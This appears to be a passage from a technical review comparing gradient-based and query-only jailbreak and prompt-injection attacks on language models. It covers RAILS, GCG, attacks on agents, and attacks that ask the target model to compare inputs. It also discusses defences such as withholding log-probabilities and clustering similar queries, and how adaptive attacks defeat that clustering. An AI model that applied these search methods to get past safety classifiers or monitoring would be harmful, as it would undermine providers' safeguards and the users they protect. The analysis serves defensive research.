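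RAILS needs a lot of queries against a resistant model. Its first success took an average of 173 iterations (about 177,000 evaluations) on Llama 2, compared with 12 iterations (about 12,000 evaluations) on Vicuna.

An attacker who only compares losses can test the same text on several models with different vocabularies. This is an advantage over using token gradients, which are tied to one model's vocabulary. Nurlanov and colleagues searched for inputs that worked on several open models at once, then tried them on older closed models. The inputs succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5% for inputs found with GCG.

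### How much does the gradient add?

The experiment by Ciosek and colleagues did not include a control version of GCG with randomly drawn candidates. The basic version of RAILS is close to that control, and it reached 42% against GCG's 45%, which suggests that most of GCG's performance comes from selecting candidates by their measured loss.

Hayase and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Vicuna 7B. They first improved GCG by searching for a promising position before trying many replacements there. With gradients, the improved attack needed about half as many loss queries as the original to reach the same success rate. With random replacements, it still outperformed the original by about 30%. If that means 30% fewer queries, removing the gradient increased the improved attack's queries by about 40%.

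*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses a much weaker random baseline, called RandomToken, to attack models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. RandomToken replaces all ten attack tokens on every try and stops if the classifier makes a mistake. In the main tests on three of the tasks, RandomToken and GCG could each try up to 1,280 candidates per example.

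Howe and colleagues treat RandomToken as the weak attack and GCG as the strong one. Training a model to resist RandomToken gave limited protection against GCG, whose success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less. Unlike RandomToken, GCG uses gradients, measures the loss of each candidate and builds on its earlier progress. The basic version of RAILS lacks only the gradient and came close to GCG, so measuring loss and building on earlier progress probably matter more than the gradient.

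*Pair-Aware Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient search with sampling search, giving the attacker full access to the model in both cases. The targets were agents, which are language models that can use tools, and an attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action. The gradient search used token gradients to shortlist replacements. The sampling search drew a token for each position at random and gradually favoured tokens that had appeared in low-loss candidates, much like an evolution strategy. In the combined attacks, one method optimised the first ten tokens and the other then optimised the remaining fifteen. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two sets of agent tasks.

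| Tasks and model | Gradient only | Sampling only | Gradient, then sampling | Sampling, then gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 50.0 | 60.2 | 89.2 |
| AgentHarm, Qwen3-8B | 86.4 | 78.4 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 57 | 55 | 100 |
| InjecAgent, Qwen3-8B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 34 |

Gradient search was ahead by 8 to 9 points on AgentHarm, while neither method was consistently ahead on InjecAgent. The sampling search measured the probability of the target action directly, while the gradient search calculated its loss in the context of the agent's latest response. The gap on AgentHarm could come from this difference in loss, the way each method proposes candidates, or the gradient.

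Sampling followed by gradient search did much better than either method alone, so the gradient can be valuable at the right stage of a search. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the order of the two methods. But reversing the order also changed which tokens each method optimised, so the experiment can't show whether the order or the choice of tokens was responsible.

### Useful replacements and dimension

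How long a random search takes depends on the share of possible replacements that lower the loss. The table shows this relationship for an attacker who draws at random from the 639,980 single-token replacements in a 20-token attack.

| Share that lower the loss | Useful replacements | Average queries to find one | Chance of at least one in 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400 | 100 | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 640 | 1,000 | 40% |
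| 0.01% | 64 | 10,000 | 5% |

The input dimension d does not appear in this calculation. If a model had twice as many coordinates per embedding, an attacker would need twice as many random directions for an equally accurate gradient estimate, but the same number of random replacements unless the share of replacements that are useful changed. That share probably falls as the attack progresses, because the easy improvements run out.

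A gradient shortlist contains a larger share of useful replacements, but this has a limited effect on each step. By the earlier rough calculation, the best of 512 shortlisted replacements is about as good as the best of 2,300 random ones. If changes in loss are normally distributed, the best of 2,300 random replacements is about 3.5 standard deviations below the average change, and the best of 512 is about 3.0 below it. If the average replacement leaves the loss unchanged, random search with 512 candidates therefore makes about 87% as much progress per step as search with the gradient shortlist. If the average replacement raises the loss by two standard deviations, the gains shrink to 1.5 and 1.0 standard deviations, and random search makes about 70% as much progress. It would then need about 1.4 times as many steps, similar to the increase in queries that Hayase and colleagues found.

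Keeping partial progress can matter far more. Suppose an attack has ten token positions and works only if three particular positions contain suitable tokens, with 1% of the vocabulary suitable at each. Redrawing all ten tokens on every try takes about a million tries on average. If each partial success is visible in the loss, changing one random position at a time and keeping improvements takes about 1,800, also without using a gradient.

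Searches with and without gradients can also reach similar success rates by finding different inputs, since many inputs may produce the same harmful reply and the attacker needs only one. The two searches in the equal-budget test, which succeeded on 42% and 45% of requests, may not even have succeeded on the same requests.

### Comparisons in words

An attacker who receives only text can ask the model itself to evaluate inputs. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* found that models were poor at rating a single input. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B how confident it was about the content of an image, nearly all its answers were 0, 5 or 95, so they did not reflect small improvements. The model was much better at judging which of two similar inputs was closer to the attacker's goal. When it wrongly judged a new input to be closer, the two were nearly equal.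 It more often missed a real improvement, which slows the search but does not send it in the wrong direction.

The attack makes a random change, prompts the model to compare the new version with the old one, and keeps the version the model selects. The three test tasks were jailbreaks, which make a model comply with a harmful request; prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model is processing; and image attacks, which make a model misidentify an object. The table compares success rates in percent before any search, after a search using log-probabilities, and after a search using comparisons in words.

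| Task and model | Before search | Log-probabilities | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28 | 56 | 98 |
| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | Not available | 40 |
| Prompt injection, GPT-4o | 23.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| Prompt injection, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8 | Not available | 62.5 |
| Image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 96.5 | 21.0 |
| Image, GPT-4o mini | 0 | 87.7 | 50.8 |
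| Image, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 | Not available | 45.6 |

The jailbreaks had a limit of 200 queries and needed an average of 4.9 on GPT-4.1 mini and 79.3 on Claude Sonnet 4. A choice between two inputs provides at most one bit of information, so five comparisons provide at most five bits, far too few to estimate a gradient with tens of thousands of coordinates. The attack can succeed this quickly only if effective inputs are common near the starting point.

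The main jailbreak tests started from strong templates that earlier researchers had tailored to each model. When the search started from random text, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. The improvement over the results before search also includes the benefit of trying more inputs, which could help even if the comparisons gave no useful information.

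The stronger baseline in these tests used log-probabilities rather than gradients, so the results don't show how the attack compares with a white-box attack. The researchers suspect that the log-probability attack did worse on GPT-4.1 mini because directly optimising for an agreeable reply triggered the model's defences. Its lower rate may therefore reflect the objective rather than the quality of the signal.

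The attacker also needs a model that can make comparisons and does not refuse to. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first image, regardless of their order. GPT-4o mini refused to make comparisons during jailbreak attempts, which left the attacker with no signal. Among the Qwen models, the image attack's success rate rose with model size, from 5.3% at 3 billion parameters to 47.4% at 72 billion.

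### Does hiding or rounding the scores protect a model?

In these 2025 tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned log-probabilities, while GPT-5 mini and the Claude models did not. Users on OpenAI's forum found in 2026 that support varied within the GPT-5 series. A service that returns some log-probabilities may still omit the ones an attack needs. For example, a list of the most likely tokens often leaves out the target token at the start of an attack, when the model is still likely to refuse.

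Withholding scores blocks attacks that need exact losses, including the direct form of RAILS. The image results are the best evidence that withholding scores can also make other attacks less effective. Without log-probabilities, attack success fell by 75 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 37 points on GPT-4o mini. On Llama-3.2-90B, however, attacks using comparisons succeeded 28.1% of the time, while those using log-probabilities succeeded only 10.5% of the time.

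The evidence that withholding scores helps defend against attacks is much weaker for text. In the prompt-injection tests, attacks using comparisons did as well as those using log-probabilities on two of the three models and better on the third. In the jailbreak tests, both kinds of attack had 100% success on three of the four models, so those results can't show a difference between them. Withholding scores also does nothing against inputs that an attacker has already optimised on open models.

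Hayase and colleagues judged that the partial restrictions OpenAI introduced in March 2024 made their attack significantly more expensive but still possible as of May that year.

Rounding would do more damage to a gradient estimate than to a search over whole tokens. Hayase and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct the same input 1,000 times and found that the loss for an eight-token target had a standard deviation of 0.068. Their token search tolerated this noise because the losses of the best and worst candidates it kept usually differed by at least 3. Rounding each log-probability to two decimal places would have produced an error in the eight-token total with a standard deviation of only about 0.008.

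An attacker estimating a gradient has to detect much smaller differences than one searching over tokens. With a smoothing radius of 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, random noise of 0.068 would add about 2,300 times as much mean squared error as sampling does. Much coarser rounding could hinder token searches too. Rounding each log-probability to the nearest whole number would give the eight-token loss an error of about 0.8. The attacker could still recognise large improvements but would miss many small ones, especially late in the search. The confidence ratings failed, which shows how a few coarse values can leave an attacker without a usable signal, although the model stated those ratings itself and they were not rounded probabilities.

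### Watching for runs of similar queries

A provider can also try to detect the attacker's search. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, against attackers who learned only whether a safety classifier had blocked each query. Although that yes-or-no result has no useful gradient, an evolutionary search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded on 77% of 35 harmful requests against a classifier that judged each query separately, with up to 250,000 queries per request. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the attack, succeeded on 80% with up to 9,600 queries.

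The defence grouped queries with similar meanings, whichever account they came from. Once a group reached five queries, a second language model classified a sample of them as an attack or not. If it flagged an attack, the defence blocked all later queries in that group. The attack success rate fell to 0% for Boundary Point Jailbreaking and 9% for PAIR. Sabolić and colleagues then showed that attacks designed against this defence could succeed on up to 100% of requests.

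These rates measure how often a harmful request got past the classifier, not whether a model then gave a harmful answer. They also cover only defences that group queries by similarity. The results support using monitoring to stop standard attacks, but not relying on it alone against an attacker who adapts.

Grouping similar text is harder than grouping similar images, because an attacker can reword a request and ordinary users often ask similar questions. A defence that triggers only after five similar queries may also be too late against an attack that needs only about five. Gradient estimation is much easier to detect, because it takes hundreds or thousands of queries, each a tiny variation on the same input.
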